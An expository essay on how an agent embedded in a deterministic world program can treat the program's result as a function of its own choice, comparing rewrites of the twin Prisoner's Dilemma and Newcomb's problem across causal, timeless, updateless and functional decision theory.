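# Rewriting a program that contains an agent as a function of the agent's choice

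## What does it mean to rewrite a program that contains an agent?

Decision theory studies how an agent should choose among actions, given what it wants and knows. Most of it assumes a function from actions to outcomes, which the agent can use to compare its actions and choose the best. But when the agent is part of a larger deterministic program, it isn't given such a function, because the program doesn't take an action as input. The program runs the agent's code, which produces one fixed action, and then returns one fixed result. To compare its actions, the agent has to treat that result as depending on its choice, which amounts to rewriting the program as a function of the choice. There are many ways to do this. They all give the same result for the action the agent actually takes, but they differ in the results they give for the other actions. In a Prisoner's Dilemma against a copy of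 the agent, for example, cooperation is better under some rewrites and defection is better under others.

### Two programs without inputs

The setting has a world program, U(), which contains the agent and returns the agent's utility as a number, and an agent program, A(), which returns the agent's action. Neither program takes input or uses randomness, so each returns the same thing every time it runs. Slepnev's *What a reduction of “could” could look like* (2010) posed the problem of choice in this form, with Python functions named world() and agent(). The letters U and A appear in Slepnev's later post, *A model of UDT with a halting oracle* (2011).

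The agent can read the source code of both programs, including its own. (A program can contain its own complete source code without paradox, using a technique called quining.) Nothing in the situation is random or hidden, so everything about it follows from text the agent already has.

The agent cannot run U() to find out what it returns, because U() would call A(), which would run U() again, and so on forever. Fallenstein (2015), in *From halting oracles to modal logic*, notes that the world program can run the agent to find out what it does, while the agent has to work out facts about the world program by abstract reasoning, for instance by proving things about it.

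Two standard puzzles fit the setting well. In Newcomb's problem, which the physicist William Newcomb devised and Robert Nozick brought to philosophers in 1969, the agent faces two boxes. A transparent box holds $1,000. An opaque box holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. The agent may take the opaque box alone or take both, and a predictor with a perfect record has already put the million in the opaque box if it foresaw the agent taking that box alone, and left it empty otherwise. As Yudkowsky tells it in *Timeless Decision Theory* (2010), the predictor has moved on to its next game before the agent chooses, so nothing the agent does now can physically alter the contents. With 1 for "opaque box only" and 2 for "both boxes", the world program is short:

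```
def U():
    opaque = 1000000 if A() == 1 else 0
    clear = 1000
    if A() == 1:
        return opaque
    return opaque + clear
```

The predictor here is a call to A(), so it predicts perfectly by running the same program earlier. U() returns 1,000,000 if A() returns 1, and 1,000 if A() returns 2.

The other puzzle is the Prisoner's Dilemma, in which each of two players either cooperates (C) or defects (D). Write PD(x, y) for the payoff to the first player when the first plays x and the second plays y. The payoffs are

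PD(C,C) = 2, PD(C,D) = 0, PD(D,C) = 3, PD(D,D) = 1,

the same numbers that Soares and Fallenstein (2014), in *Toward Idealized Decision Theory*, use. Whatever the second player does, the first gets exactly one point more by defecting. Yet two cooperators get 2 each and two defectors get 1 each.

In the twin Prisoner's Dilemma, A() plays once against a copy, A'(), a program that returns the same output as A() even if its code looks different.

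```
def U():
    return PD(A(), A'())
```

U() returns only the first player's payoff, so an agent that cares about U() is selfish and indifferent to its copy's payoff. Since the two moves always match, U() can be 2 or 1 but never 3 or 0, although those numbers are in the payoff table and play a large part in the dispute.

### One number where a choice needs two

To choose between C and D, the agent needs to know its payoff for each, F(C) and F(D). If A() returns C, then U() returns 2 every time it runs, so F(C) is 2. Running U() never gives F(D), because the agent never defects in any run. Someone outside the program could replace A() with D in the source of U() and run the edited version, but they would first have to decide whether to edit the copy as well.

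Demski and Garrabrant (2019), in *Embedded Agency*, contrast two characters, Alexei and Emmy. Alexei plays a video game that takes in button presses and returns pixels, so he can compare different sequences of presses and choose the best. Emmy lives inside the environment she is trying to improve, and her action is one more fact about that environment. The usual rule for choosing, arg max, takes a function from actions to rewards and returns the action with the highest reward. Alexei has such a function, but Emmy doesn't. Applying arg max to a program like U() is what a programmer would call a type error, because arg max takes a function as input and U() evaluates to a number.

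A rewrite supplies the function. It is a function F of an action x that gives the actual utility when x is the actual action:

F(A()) = U().

In the twin Prisoner's Dilemma, let F(x) = PD(x, x). If A() returns C, then F(A()) = PD(C, C) = 2, and U() is also 2. If A() returns D, both are 1. F is therefore a rewrite of U, and it makes cooperation the better choice.

The definition is weak, though, because it constrains F only at the action the agent actually takes. If A() returns C, then F(C) must be 2, but F(D) can be any number. The result of comparing F(C) with F(D) therefore depends on a value the definition doesn't fix.

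The free value answers the question "What would U() have returned if A() had returned D?" even when A() is a fixed program that does not return D. The answer is a logical counterfactual. An ordinary counterfactual, such as what would have happened if it had rained yesterday, describes a world that could have existed, but there is no possible world in which this same code, run correctly, returns something else. Soares and Fallenstein (2015), in *Two Attempts to Formalize Counterpossible Reasoning in Deterministic Settings*, point out that some impossible suppositions still seem to make sense. Most people who know the subject would agree that much of the internet's encryption would fail if P equalled NP (roughly, if every puzzle whose solutions are quick to check were also quick to solve), and they would presumably still agree after somebody proved that P does not equal NP. Classical logic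 does not support this intuition, because in it a false premise implies every conclusion. If the agent cooperates, "if A() = D then U() = 1" and "if A() = D then U() = 3" are both true.

### When two programs are the same

In the twin Prisoner's Dilemma, A'() is a copy of A(). "Copy" could mean any of four kinds of sameness, and much depends on which one is meant.

Two programs may have the same text, character for character. If they are deterministic and take no inputs, they will then run the same steps and produce the same result. But renaming a variable in one of them makes the texts differ, even though its behavior doesn't change.

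Two programs may be equivalent only in the sense that they have the same output. The definition of a copy uses this sense, and Nesov (2010) needs it in *Controlling Constant Programs* for a version of Newcomb's problem. In that version, the predictor runs a differently written program, agent2(), which returns the same output as agent() but need not otherwise resemble it.

Two programs are provably equivalent when a fixed formal theory proves that their outputs are equal. The usual choice is Peano arithmetic (PA), the standard formal theory of the natural numbers. It consists of a short list of axioms about zero, the next number, addition and multiplication, together with the principle of induction. PA deals only with numbers, but a number can encode a program's text, which is a finite string of symbols, or the full record of a program's run. "A() = C" then abbreviates a long sentence of arithmetic,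 meaning that the program with a certain code number halts and returns the number that stands for C. A proof is a finite list of such sentences in which every line is an axiom or follows from earlier lines by a fixed rule, so a machine can check it.

If two programs halt, take no input and return the same output, they are provably equivalent, because the step-by-step record of each run can be converted into a proof of what that program returns. In practice, a limit on proof length separates having the same output from being provably equivalent. A() can't use a proof that retraces its whole run while it is still deciding, because the run includes the deciding. The agent needs a shorter proof that A() = A'(), one that doesn't establish what either returns, perhaps by showing that one text is the other with the variables renamed. In the 2015 paper, Soares and Fallenstein ask how an agent could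 always recognise its own algorithm in a foreign programming language or in deliberately scrambled code, and they leave the question open.

Lastly, two programs that take inputs may compute the same function, giving equal outputs on every input. For programs without inputs, this just means giving the same output. A loop that adds up the numbers from 1 to n and a single line that returns n(n+1)/2 share almost no text, but PA proves by induction that they agree for every n. Wei Dai (2009) uses this relation in *Towards a New Decision Theory*, since the agents there receive an input that holds their memories and observations. When programs take inputs, they can compute the same function even though PA cannot prove it. For example, suppose a program returns 1 if its input encodes a PA proof of 0 = 1, and returns 0 otherwise. If PA is consistent, this program agrees on every input with the one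 that always returns 0, but by Gödel's second incompleteness theorem PA cannot prove that it does.

That collapse makes the definition of a copy seem too broad. Suppose A() deliberates at length and returns C. The one-line program `return "C"` has the same output, and PA proves the two equivalent, so the definition counts it as a copy. But hardly anyone would say that the one-line program would have returned D if the agent had chosen D, whereas it seems a real twin would have. The sameness that matters for choice seems to involve outputs that the programs never produce, and a rewrite was supposed to determine those outputs.

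A reader of Slepnev's 2010 post raised a related worry that many programs compute the same function, but an agent with limited resources can prove different facts about different ones. The reader suggested that perhaps an agent's preferences should be about the function rather than the program. The reply was that a program without inputs defines only a constant, and that how the program defines the constant matters for the decision, not which constant it is. The number 2, for example, contains no trace of the agent, so anything the agent can infer about how its choice affects the result has to come from the text of U(), where the agent does appear.

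### Where the question came from

The academic standard is causal decision theory, which ranks actions by their physical effects and holds fixed everything they cannot cause. In the twin Prisoner's Dilemma, the copy's move is held fixed. Soares and Fallenstein give the calculation: if the copy cooperates with probability p, the agent expects 2p from cooperating and 2p + 1 from defecting, so it should defect whatever p is. The result depends, oddly, on how one writes the program. If U() calls A() twice, even a causal reasoner counts both calls as its own move and cooperates. The formulation agreed on in the comments under *Difference between CDT and ADT/UDT as constant programs* (2012) therefore gives the second player a different name but the same source code, and the causal agent then defects.

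Yudkowsky's timeless decision theory treats the decision as the output of an abstract computation, so everything in the world that runs the same computation varies with the choice. In Wei Dai's updateless decision theory, which built on online discussion of Yudkowsky's then unpublished idea, the agent asks what follows if its own program returns one output rather than another on a given input, without first using that input to rule out possible worlds. Dai described the physical universe as a program that runs the agent as a subroutine, and left the hard part, working out what follows, to an unspecified "mathematical intuition subroutine". In the later functional decision theory, the agent treats its decision as the output of a fixed mathematical function and asks which output would have the best result (Yudkowsky and Soares 2017, *Functional Decision Theory*). All three theories recommend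 that an agent cooperate with a copy of itself.

Slepnev's 2010 version, which credits Yudkowsky, Dai and Nesov, reduced the problem to world() and agent() and replaced Dai's unspecified subroutine with a concrete search for proofs. It removed the inputs and the uncertainty, leaving the question of how a fixed output depends on a fixed part of the program. That question also arises in functional decision theory. Levinstein and Soares (2020), in *Cheating Death in Damascus*, note that a full statement of the theory will need an account of logical counterfactuals and of when two algorithms are similar.

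A rewrite is canonical if a general rule picks it out without help from whoever states the problem. Such a rule would take the source code of U() and A() and return F. It would have to work even when the agent's code isn't separated from the rest of the program. A reply under Slepnev's 2011 post points out that nobody tells the agent where its copies are, so it has to find them in the text of the world program. Is there a rule that always picks the right F?

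## Why are there many rewrites, and what do they recommend?

A rule for picking the right F would have to single out one of many candidates. Suppose the agent has n actions and the utility can take k different values. A rewrite must return U() when given the action that A() returns. For each of the other n − 1 actions, it can return any of the k values, independently of the others, so there are k^(n−1) different rewrites. With ten actions and ten possible utilities, that is a billion.

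Any two of these rewrites agree at A(), so if they are different functions, they must differ at an action the agent doesn't take. The agent needs the values at such actions to make its choice. The definition also allows almost any recommendation. For any action b that the agent doesn't take, some rewrite gives b the highest utility of all the actions, and so recommends b, unless U() is the highest possible utility. Unless U() is the lowest possible utility, some rewrite also puts every alternative below A(), and so recommends what the agent already does.

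### Five rewrites of the twin Prisoner's Dilemma

Here are five rewrites of U() = PD(A(), A'()). Each pair of numbers gives F(C) and then F(D).

| F(x) | If A() returns C | If A() returns D | Recommended action |
|---|---|---|---|
| PD(x, x) | 2, 1 | 2, 1 | C |
| PD(x, A'()) | 2, 3 | 0, 1 | D |
| PD(A(), x) | 2, 0 | 3, 1 | C |
| U() | 2, 2 | 1, 1 | either |
| U() if x equals A(), otherwise 100 | 2, 100 | 100, 1 | the one A() doesn't return |

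All five satisfy F(A()) = U(): F(C) is 2 whenever the agent cooperates, and F(D) is 1 whenever it defects.

The top four rewrites come from substitution, which means replacing chosen parts of the world program with the variable x. PD(A(), A'()) has two such parts, and a rewrite can replace both, either, or neither. With these payoffs, a player always loses 1 point by cooperating and always gains 2 points if the other player cooperates. Replacing only A() therefore makes cooperation lose 1 point, replacing only A'() makes it gain 2, and replacing both makes it gain 1 overall. Replacing neither leaves the constant U(), under which the choice makes no difference.

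In the rewrite PD(A(), x), the agent's choice sets the copy's move while the agent's own move stays as it was. Hardly anyone would defend that as a description of the game, yet it favors cooperation by a wider margin than PD(x, x) does. So even if cooperation is correct, a rewrite that recommends it isn't necessarily right.

These four substitutions happen to produce every rewrite whose values come from the payoff table. With two actions and four payoffs, there are 4^1 = 4 such rewrites. If A() returns C, the substitutions give F(D) the values 1, 3, 0 and 2, which are all four payoffs. So in this game, requiring a rewrite to come from substitution excludes only rewrites with payoffs that aren't in the table.

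The rewrite with the made-up payoff of 100 is just as perverse if 100 is replaced with 3, because U() is never more than 2, so the action the agent doesn't take always looks better. With 3, the rewrite has the same values as PD(x, A'()) if the agent cooperates and as PD(A(), x) if it defects.

### Self-consistency

A better reason to reject the rewrite with 100 in it is that no agent can always follow its recommendation. Such an agent would have to return D if it returns C, and C if it returns D. This suggests testing whether a rewrite is self-consistent. A rewrite is self-consistent if A() returns an action that the rewrite recommends, which means that no action has a higher value under F than the one A() returns.

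A similar idea in philosophy is Richard Jeffrey's notion of a ratifiable act, which is roughly an act that is optimal if chosen (Skyrms 1990, *Ratifiability and the Logic of Decision*). Jeffrey introduced it to handle cases like Newcomb's problem, where an act is evidence about something it doesn't cause.

The test doesn't settle the twin Prisoner's Dilemma. PD(x, x) passes if the agent cooperates, because it returns 2 for cooperating and 1 for defecting. PD(x, A'()) passes if the agent defects, because it then returns 1 for defecting and 0 for cooperating. The cooperator ends up with more, but the defector can't learn that from PD(x, A'()).

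The test excludes little. If j of the k possible utilities are no higher than U(), then j^(n−1) rewrites pass. In the twin Prisoner's Dilemma, three of the four rewrites pass if the agent cooperates, and two pass if it defects. The constant rewrite always passes, even for an agent that takes the worst action available, because it gives every action the same utility.

Using probabilities doesn't solve the problem. An agent might work out what to expect from defecting by conditioning on the statement that it defects. But if the agent knows that it won't defect, this means dividing zero by zero, as Demski and Garrabrant point out.

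Gary Drescher, who discussed Newcomb's problem in the book *Good and Real*, constructed a case in which an agent's probabilities are coherent but still lead it to a bad choice. A safe action pays 5. A risky action pays 10 if a statement G is false and nothing if G is true, and G is true exactly when the agent's probability for G is below 0.1. Drescher found what appeared to be a coherent set of probabilities in which G has probability 0.1 and the agent is almost certain to play safe, but G is more likely than not given that the agent takes the risk. The risky action would have an expected payoff of 9 using the overall probability of G, but less than 5 using the probability of G given that the agent takes the risk. The agent therefore plays safe, as it expected to, and never finds out whether that conditional probability was reasonable. Drescher noted that, if the construction is sound, the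 agent needs something more than coherence to decide which probabilities to use.

### What stays the same when the action changes

Building a rewrite by substitution requires deciding what stays the same when the action changes. Nisan (2018) shows in *Counterfactuals, thick and thin* that the facts alone don't determine this. When someone guesses heads and a coin lands tails, those facts leave open how it would have landed if they had guessed tails.

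The obvious answer is that the coin would still have landed tails, which holds the coin fixed and varies the guess. One could instead vary the guess and hold fixed the XOR ("exclusive or") of the guess and the coin, which is 1 if they differ and 0 if they match. Here the XOR is 1, so the coin must still differ from the guess and would have landed heads.

It is silly to say that a different guess would have turned the coin over, but this fits the facts as well as saying that the coin would have stayed the same. A long record of guesses and flips wouldn't settle the matter, because if the coin is fair and independent of the guess, then so is the XOR of the two. A causal model in which guessing doesn't move coins rules out the silly answer, but Nisan worries that nobody has such a model for logical facts, such as what a program returns. Logical induction, the best available method for handling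 uncertainty about these facts, gives only a joint distribution, which is a probability for each combination of facts. Nisan calls any counterfactual that fits the distribution "thin", so both answers about the coin are thin. A "thick" concept would determine which is better, but Nisan wrote in 2018 that no one had yet formalized one for logical uncertainty.

Readers looked for a reason to prefer one rewrite. One thought that the question was about physics, because saying "tails" instead of "heads" might disturb a coin in the air. Nisan asked about a guess made after the flip but before anyone looks, and the reader agreed that the coin would then stay as it was. Another reader, in the discussion of Nisan's post, replaced the guess, the coin and the XOR with three letters. Any two of them determine the third in the same way, so there is no algebraic reason to treat one as less basic than the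 others. Someone also suggested holding the simpler variable fixed, but saw that if the coin is defined in terms of the XOR, the coin looks like the more complicated one.

The twin Prisoner's Dilemma involves the same choice of what to hold fixed. The XOR of the two moves is 0 because they match. Varying the agent's move while holding the copy's move fixed gives PD(x, A'()). Holding the XOR fixed instead makes the copy's move change with the agent's, which gives PD(x, x). Holding the XOR fixed was absurd in the coin example, but many people think it is the only sensible option here, because the two moves match for a reason, whereas the guess and the coin differed by luck.

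The agent's probabilities can reflect this reason only until the agent knows its own move. Before then, if the agent is sure that the moves match, the copy's move isn't independent of its own, and conditioning on either action leads to PD(x, x). Afterward, the copy's move and the XOR are both known constants, and the probabilities no longer give a reason to hold one fixed rather than the other.

### Where the decision theories part ways

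Causal decision theory rewrites the program as PD(x, A'()), while timeless, updateless and functional decision theory rewrite it as PD(x, x). Both sides agree on the payoffs and the code, and that the moves will match. They disagree about F(D) if the agent cooperates, and about F(C) if it defects.

In *Counterpossibles, Functional Decision Theory, and Artificial Agents*, Kocurek says that a causal agent supposes that it performs a certain act, while a functional agent supposes that its decision algorithm outputs that act. If one algorithm produces both players' moves, supposing a different output changes both moves, but supposing a different act changes only the agent's own.

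Defenders of cooperation often object that the causal agent is imagining something impossible. Soares and Fallenstein, for example, object that it varies one move and holds the other constant, although one player cannot cooperate while the other defects. That is correct, and it is why PD(x, A'()) contains a 3 or a 0 that U() can never return. But PD(x, x) also contains an impossible value. If A() returns C, then U() can't return 1 any more than it can return 3. Soares and Fallenstein grant in a footnote that, in a purely formal sense, no supposition of this kind is more valid than another. Since both rewrites involve impossible values, the case for PD(x, x) has to be that an impossible world in which the two programs still match is a better guide to action than one in which they differ. That seems plausible, but it needs its own argument.

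Kocurek, who favors causal decision theory, offers functional decision theory a partial solution to the problem of reasoning from an impossible supposition. Most people don't know exactly which algorithm produces their decisions. When they suppose that "my algorithm" returns D, they can be imagining a possible world in which they run a different algorithm, so they don't need to suppose that a mathematical function has an output it doesn't have. This works for an agent that is unsure of its own code, but Kocurek accepts that the problem remains for an agent that has read its code, as the agent in U() has.

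Drescher thought that cooperation's defenders had the right answer but hadn't justified it. Replying to early versions of timeless and updateless decision theory, Drescher asked what entitles an agent to infer "if I took both boxes, the simulation would too" rather than "if I took both boxes, the simulation wouldn't match me, though in fact it does". In updateless decision theory, the first inference comes from using one variable for the agent's program at several places in the world program. Drescher wrote another world program for a version of Newcomb's problem with two transparent boxes, in which the predictor examines a separate constant that equals the agent's program. An agent reasoning from that version takes both boxes, as a causal theorist would recommend. Drescher agreed that the version with the shared variable was correct and wanted to know why. The same objection applies to PD(x,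 x), because writing x twice assumes that the copy's move depends on the agent's choice, which is the point in dispute.

### An agent that can't prove two programs equal

*Difference between CDT and ADT/UDT as constant programs*, by a writer using the name gRR, tries to explain the difference without assuming the answer. It divides an agent into three modules. The Simulator runs a program that takes no inputs, and stops if it hasn't found the output within a limited number of steps. The Correlator compares the code of two functions and looks for a proof, up to some length, that they are equal. The Executive divides time between the other two, looks for statements of the form "if I return x, then U() returns u", and returns the best action it finds.

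On this account, a causal agent has a Simulator but no Correlator, and it can't simulate itself or its copy to the end. In the comments, gRR described how such an agent works. It runs each function in U() for its share of the available steps. If a function takes too long, the agent replaces the result with a new variable. This leaves U() as a formula in several unknowns, one of which is the agent's own output. The agent then assigns probabilities to the other unknowns and picks the action with the highest expected value.

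In the twin Prisoner's Dilemma, the formula is PD(x, y), where x is the agent's move and y is its copy's. Defecting scores one point more than cooperating whatever probability the agent gives to y being C, so the agent defects. An agent with a Correlator proves that A() and A'() are equal and replaces y with x. Its formula is then PD(x, x), so it cooperates.

This account doesn't capture what causal theorists believe, though it has the attraction of turning a dispute about counterfactuals into a difference in what two agents can prove. In the version of the game that Soares and Fallenstein describe, each player knows that the other is identical, and causal reasoning still leads to defection. An agent without a Correlator defects because it doesn't know that A() = A'(), but a causal theorist could have a complete proof of this and still defect, denying that the copy's move would have been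 different if the theorist had chosen differently.

Readers also asked how much a Correlator needs to know. gRR hoped that running programs and comparing source code would be enough. One reader objected that an agent too weak to run two functions f and g should still be able to see that f() + g() equals g() + f(), which requires knowing a fact about addition. gRR showed how to get that fact by comparing two recursive definitions of addition, but conceded that the agent would then have to compare arbitrary pieces of code, including code that appears nowhere in U().

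The convention of giving the second player a separate name but the same code, which makes the causal agent defect, comes from the same discussion. A reader took the symmetric Prisoner's Dilemma to be a world program with two identical calls to the agent, PD(A(), A()), and asked whether a defector picks one call at random as "myself" and treats the other as somebody else. gRR answered that it doesn't, because even a causal agent controls both calls and so cooperates. In Newcomb's problem, two calls to one function correspond to an agent that can't tell whether it is the real chooser or the predictor's simulation, and a causal agent in that position takes only the opaque box. Copying the code under a new name changes only the causal agent's recommendation, from C to D. The steps that each player's program carries out and the number U() returns stay the same. Removing the duplicate would change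 the recommendation back to C.

Outside a program, it is hard to say which version is accurate. Demski and Garrabrant imagine two robots with the same source code and the same past experiences. Someone modelling them could write one function and call it twice, or write the function out twice. Demski and Garrabrant say that whether each robot controls both moves or only its own depends on how one draws the boundary around "yourself". The modeller draws that boundary by choosing how to write the program, before the agent starts to reason.

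## Can the problem statement supply the right function?

If the modeller draws the boundary anyway, perhaps they should draw it openly and give the agent the result. On this view, a decision problem is by definition a function from strategies to outcomes, so a description that leaves the function unclear is incomplete. The agent then has the function that arg max takes as input and doesn't have to infer it from the text.

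### A world that takes a strategy as its argument

A strategy, or policy, is a function that takes whatever information the agent has when it acts and returns an action. The world program takes a strategy as its argument. It can call the strategy any number of times, each time passing in what the agent would know at that point, but it may not refer to the agent in any other way. A decision theory is then a separate program that reads the text of the world program and returns a strategy. With W(s) for the world program and s for the strategy, the twin Prisoner's Dilemma becomes

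```
def W(s):
    my_move = s()
    twin_move = s()
    return PD(my_move, twin_move)
```

The players receive no information, so the only deterministic strategies are to cooperate and to defect. W returns 2 for cooperating and 1 for defecting, so the agent should cooperate. Newcomb's problem has the same form, because the predictor calls s() to decide whether to fill the opaque box and the player's choice is another call to s(). An unreliable predictor is just as easy to write. If it errs at random 1% of the time, taking only the opaque box is worth $990,000 on average and taking both is worth $11,000.

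This doesn't require a theory of logical counterfactuals. The value of defecting is what W returns when run on the strategy of defecting, so nobody has to suppose that a fixed program returned something other than what it did. Writing a problem this way also shows what it leaves unspecified. For example, an author who says that the other player is "just like you" has to decide whether that player's move is s().

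The author also has to decide what information each call passes in, and this can change the answer. A reader of *Controlling Constant Programs* suggested giving the agent a player number, so that one program could play both sides of a Prisoner's Dilemma with slightly unequal payoffs. Nesov replied that it didn't seem natural to use one agent program for different players. Numbering the players in W turns its two calls into s(1) and s(2), which allows four strategies instead of two. The best is to defect as player 1 and cooperate as player 2, since W counts only player 1's payoff. It earns 3, which a player can never get against a true copy.

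### Causal decision theory as an overriding assignment

The same notation can express causal decision theory. In Judea Pearl's theory of causation, an intervention sets a variable to a chosen value and cuts its link to whatever normally determines it. In a program, that takes one extra line:

```
def W(s, x):
    my_move = s()
    twin_move = s()
    my_move = x
    return PD(my_move, twin_move)
```

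The added line overwrites the player's own move after the program has computed both moves. The result is PD(x, s()), where defecting scores one point more than cooperating, whatever s is.

This suggests that the two sides disagree about the world, not about how to choose. Suppose an agent's hardware runs a strategy that takes only the opaque box. The predictor examines the strategy and puts the million in. A cosmic ray then flips a bit in the hardware, so the agent takes both boxes and leaves with $1,001,000. If agents could intervene in their own choices like this without the predictor foreseeing it, they should take both boxes, but if their choices can come only from the strategy the predictor examined, they should take only the opaque box.

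A causal theorist can be certain that no cosmic ray will strike and still recommend defecting, because one can use Pearl's operator to work out what depends on what without expecting an intervention. Both sides also agree about U(), which has no overriding line. Writing the twin's move as s() therefore assumes what Drescher wanted the defenders of cooperation to justify.

### A true statement that misleads the agent

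The strategy view relies on the problem's author to put the parameter in the right places. Nesov argues in *Controlling Constant Programs* that a stated function can be accurate and still lead the agent to the wrong choice. The argument starts with Newcomb's problem written as a program, world(), which calls the agent once for the prediction and once for the choice. Anyone can replace each call with the agent's full code, which removes the two obvious places for a parameter and leaves nothing in the text to mark what the agent controls.

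The next version, world2(), is the one whose predictor is a differently written copy, A'():

```
def world2():
    opaque = 1000000 if A'() == 1 else 0
    if A() == 1:
        return opaque
    return opaque + 1000
```

An agent that searches this text for its own code, or for calls to it, will find only the choice, so it will conclude that it controls which boxes it takes but not the prediction.

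In world3(x), the agent doesn't have to search, because the problem includes an explicit parameter for its action:

```
def world3(x):
    opaque = 1000000 if A'() == 1 else 0
    if x == 1:
        return opaque
    return opaque + 1000
```

The value A() returns becomes x. If A'() returns 1, world3 gives 1,000,000 for taking the opaque box and 1,001,000 for taking both. If A'() returns 2, world3 gives 0 for the opaque box and 1,000 for both. Taking both is better by 1,000 in either case, so an agent that maximizes world3(x) takes both. A'() then returns 2 as well, and the agent gets 1,000.

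Everything in the problem statement was true. The function world3(x) is a rewrite of world2(), since world3(A()) = world2(), and it correctly describes how the program uses the agent's action. The agent's error, which Nesov calls explicit dependence bias, is to give special weight to the dependence written as a parameter and neglect the equally important dependence through A'().

The remedy is to put the agent back in and remove the parameter:

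```
def world3'():
    return world3(A())
```

With the code of world3 written out, this is world2() again. Nesov wants the agent to ignore how the program was divided and work out every dependence from the definitions of the agent and the world. The author of the problem then needs to specify only the utility of the actual world, not what would happen if the agent acted otherwise or how good that would be. Nesov named this "ambient control" because the agent may affect the result from anywhere in the program, and part of its task is to find out where.

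A commenter on *Controlling Constant Programs* thought agent() should be called choice() or decision(), since the agent's beliefs and preferences seemed to be in world(). Nesov answered that world() is part of the agent and would become the agent's preference in a later version of the theory. If so, there may be no outside author to put the parameter in the right places. The agent has a description of what it cares about and must work out for itself how its choice affects the things described.

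### Can anyone check for hidden references?

A defender of the strategy view can reply that world3(x) breaks the rule, because it refers to the agent through A'() as well as through its argument. The properly stated problem would have s() in both places. This reply works only if there is a way to tell whether a world program obeys the rule.

One suggestion is to compile world3(x), which would catch a call to an agent defined elsewhere but not a copy of the agent inside the program. A compiler reports an error when a program uses a name that has no definition, but whoever writes world3(x) can paste in the agent's entire source code under the name A'(), with every variable renamed, and the program will compile. It would also compile if the copy were scrambled and run in an interpreter on an emulated computer, inside a simulation of a planet with billions of inhabitants.

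Another reply is that the author writes the world program before the decision theory produces a strategy, so the author can't have copied that strategy. An author who wants copies in the world has to include the rules for making them, which means calling s().

That is true of the strategy, but not of the program T that chooses it. T's code can exist before anyone writes the world. The author can put a disguised copy of T into the world program and use quining to include the world program's own text. The copy works out which strategy T chooses for this world, without using s. If the author edits the world, T may choose a different strategy, but the copy will choose it too.

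It is also unclear what the rule should exclude. Excluding only code whose text matches the agent's would allow a renamed copy, while excluding all code with the same output as the agent would also exclude unrelated one-line programs. For example, a donor might have filled the box for reasons that have nothing to do with the agent, and a program describing this could easily contain the line `return 1`. The rule would have to exclude exactly those parts of the program, other than s, that depend on the agent's choice, and anyone who can identify those parts already knows how to write the function.

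The rule is still good advice for an author who knows what depends on what. But nobody wrote the actual world to follow the rule, and the world may depend on an agent's choice in ways too convoluted for the agent to trace, in which case knowing that a correct W(s) exists doesn't help the agent find it.

### Fair problems

A more modest proposal is to restrict the theory to well-behaved problems. A world program without inputs can describe strange ones, such as a world that pays the agent a dollar if the agent's source code, read as a number, is prime. On the strategy view, this isn't a decision problem. One could also count it as a decision problem without harm, since every action has the same result.

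Worlds that reward an agent for how it thinks are more troublesome. The reference entry *fair problem class* defines a class of problems as fair if payoffs depend only on agents' choices and policies, and not directly on their algorithms. For example, a problem is fair if it pays $10 for choosing X and nothing for choosing Y. It would be unfair if it paid the $10 only to an agent that chooses X because X comes first in the alphabet, and nothing to one that chooses X because it wants the money.

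Fairness is harder to define with several players. An opponent that cooperates only with blue-eyed agents is unfair. A second opponent might cooperate only with agents that the first one cooperates with, or only with agents that cooperate with the first. In the latter case it responds only to behavior, but that behavior may itself depend on eye color. A definition that excludes this must require fair opponents to respond only to behavior in fair problems, which makes the definition circular.

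A world program with a slot for a single agent's code poses a fair problem if any two agents that return the same action get the same outcome. Every fair problem therefore has a function F, where F(x) is the outcome for any agent that returns x. To find F(x), one can put the one-line program `return x` in the slot and run the result. This seems to give a canonical rewrite without any impossible suppositions.

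But F depends on where the slot is. If world2() has a slot only for the player, F is world3(x), which returns more for taking both boxes. If one slot supplies both the player and the predictor, F returns 1,000,000 for taking the opaque box and 1,000 for taking both boxes. Both problems are fair, and both versions of F are rewrites of world2().

In one awkward case, a predictor always simulates an agent that uses timeless decision theory, whoever the player is, and fills the opaque box if the simulated agent takes only that box. The simulated agent does, so the opaque box contains $1,000,000 for every player. This makes the problem fair, and its function F gives a higher payoff for taking both boxes. A causal agent takes both and gets $1,001,000. A player who uses timeless decision theory proves that its choice matches the simulation's, takes only the opaque box, and gets $1,000,000. For this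 player, however, the situation is world2(), while F is world3(x). If agents using timeless decision theory followed F here, the simulated agent would also take both boxes, and the player would get $1,000.

A similar construction defeats any decision theory T. The world computes which action T chooses in this very problem, then pays 1 to an agent that takes that action and 2 to an agent that takes any other. The problem is fair because T's choice is a fixed fact and payoffs depend only on the player's action. T gets 1, and a one-line program that returns a different action gets 2, so no decision theory does best on every fair problem.

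F is well defined in these problems, but T can't work it out in time, because that would require knowing its own choice. Telling an agent what F is can remove this obstacle. For any provably fair problem, one can add to PA finitely many true axioms that state the values of F, so that an agent searching for proofs in the enlarged theory gets the best outcome available to any agent. This agent differs from T because it uses the enlarged theory, and it has its own fair problem that it can't beat. Whoever writes the axioms must already know F.

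### Several ways to divide one world

*Cartesian Frames* (Garrabrant, Herrmann and Lopez-Wild, 2021) develops a mathematical theory of how to divide a world into an agent and an environment. A Cartesian frame consists of a set of acts for the agent, a set of states for the environment, and a function that gives an outcome for each pair of act and state. It is a decision table with acts as rows and states as columns. Different divisions of the same world give different frames, and the theory provides operations for moving between frames.

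The twin Prisoner's Dilemma shows how much the division between agent and environment matters. If the two players are treated as a single agent, that agent has four acts, one for each pair of moves, and its environment has only one state. "Externalizing" the copy's move transfers that choice from the agent to the environment. "Committing" restricts the agent to some of its acts, here the two in which the moves match.

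| Frame | Acts | Environment | Utilities | Best act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The team | CC, CD, DC, DD | one state | 2, 0, 3, 1 | DC |
| After externalizing the copy's move | C, D | copy plays C or D | C: 2 or 0; D: 3 or 1 | D |
| After committing to matching moves | CC, DD | one state | 2, 1 | CC |

The team's best act is the strategy that the numbered players chose. Externalizing gives the causal theorist's table, and committing gives PD(x, x). Garrabrant and colleagues would call the agents in these last two frames "subagents" of the team. Two frames are equivalent in their theory if they differ only in duplicate rows or columns. None of the three frames here has duplicates, so they represent different situations.

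All three contain the actual outcome, whether the players cooperate or defect. Garrabrant and colleagues assume that an agent can freely choose among its acts, and study how frames relate to each other. Their theory makes the ambiguity precise, but they didn't design it to determine which frame belongs to a program whose output is fixed.

Stipulating the function works well for someone outside the program. The organizer of a tournament can write W(s), run it on each entrant's strategy and compare the scores, and so observe the result of defecting. Soares and Fallenstein treat choosing among policies and reasoning about logical counterfactuals as two separate insights. W(s) makes choosing among policies straightforward, but they regard how to construct the counterfactual environment in a deterministic setting as an open question. An agent that has only the text of U() still has to decide which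 parts of it to replace with s.

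## Is it enough to replace every copy of the agent?

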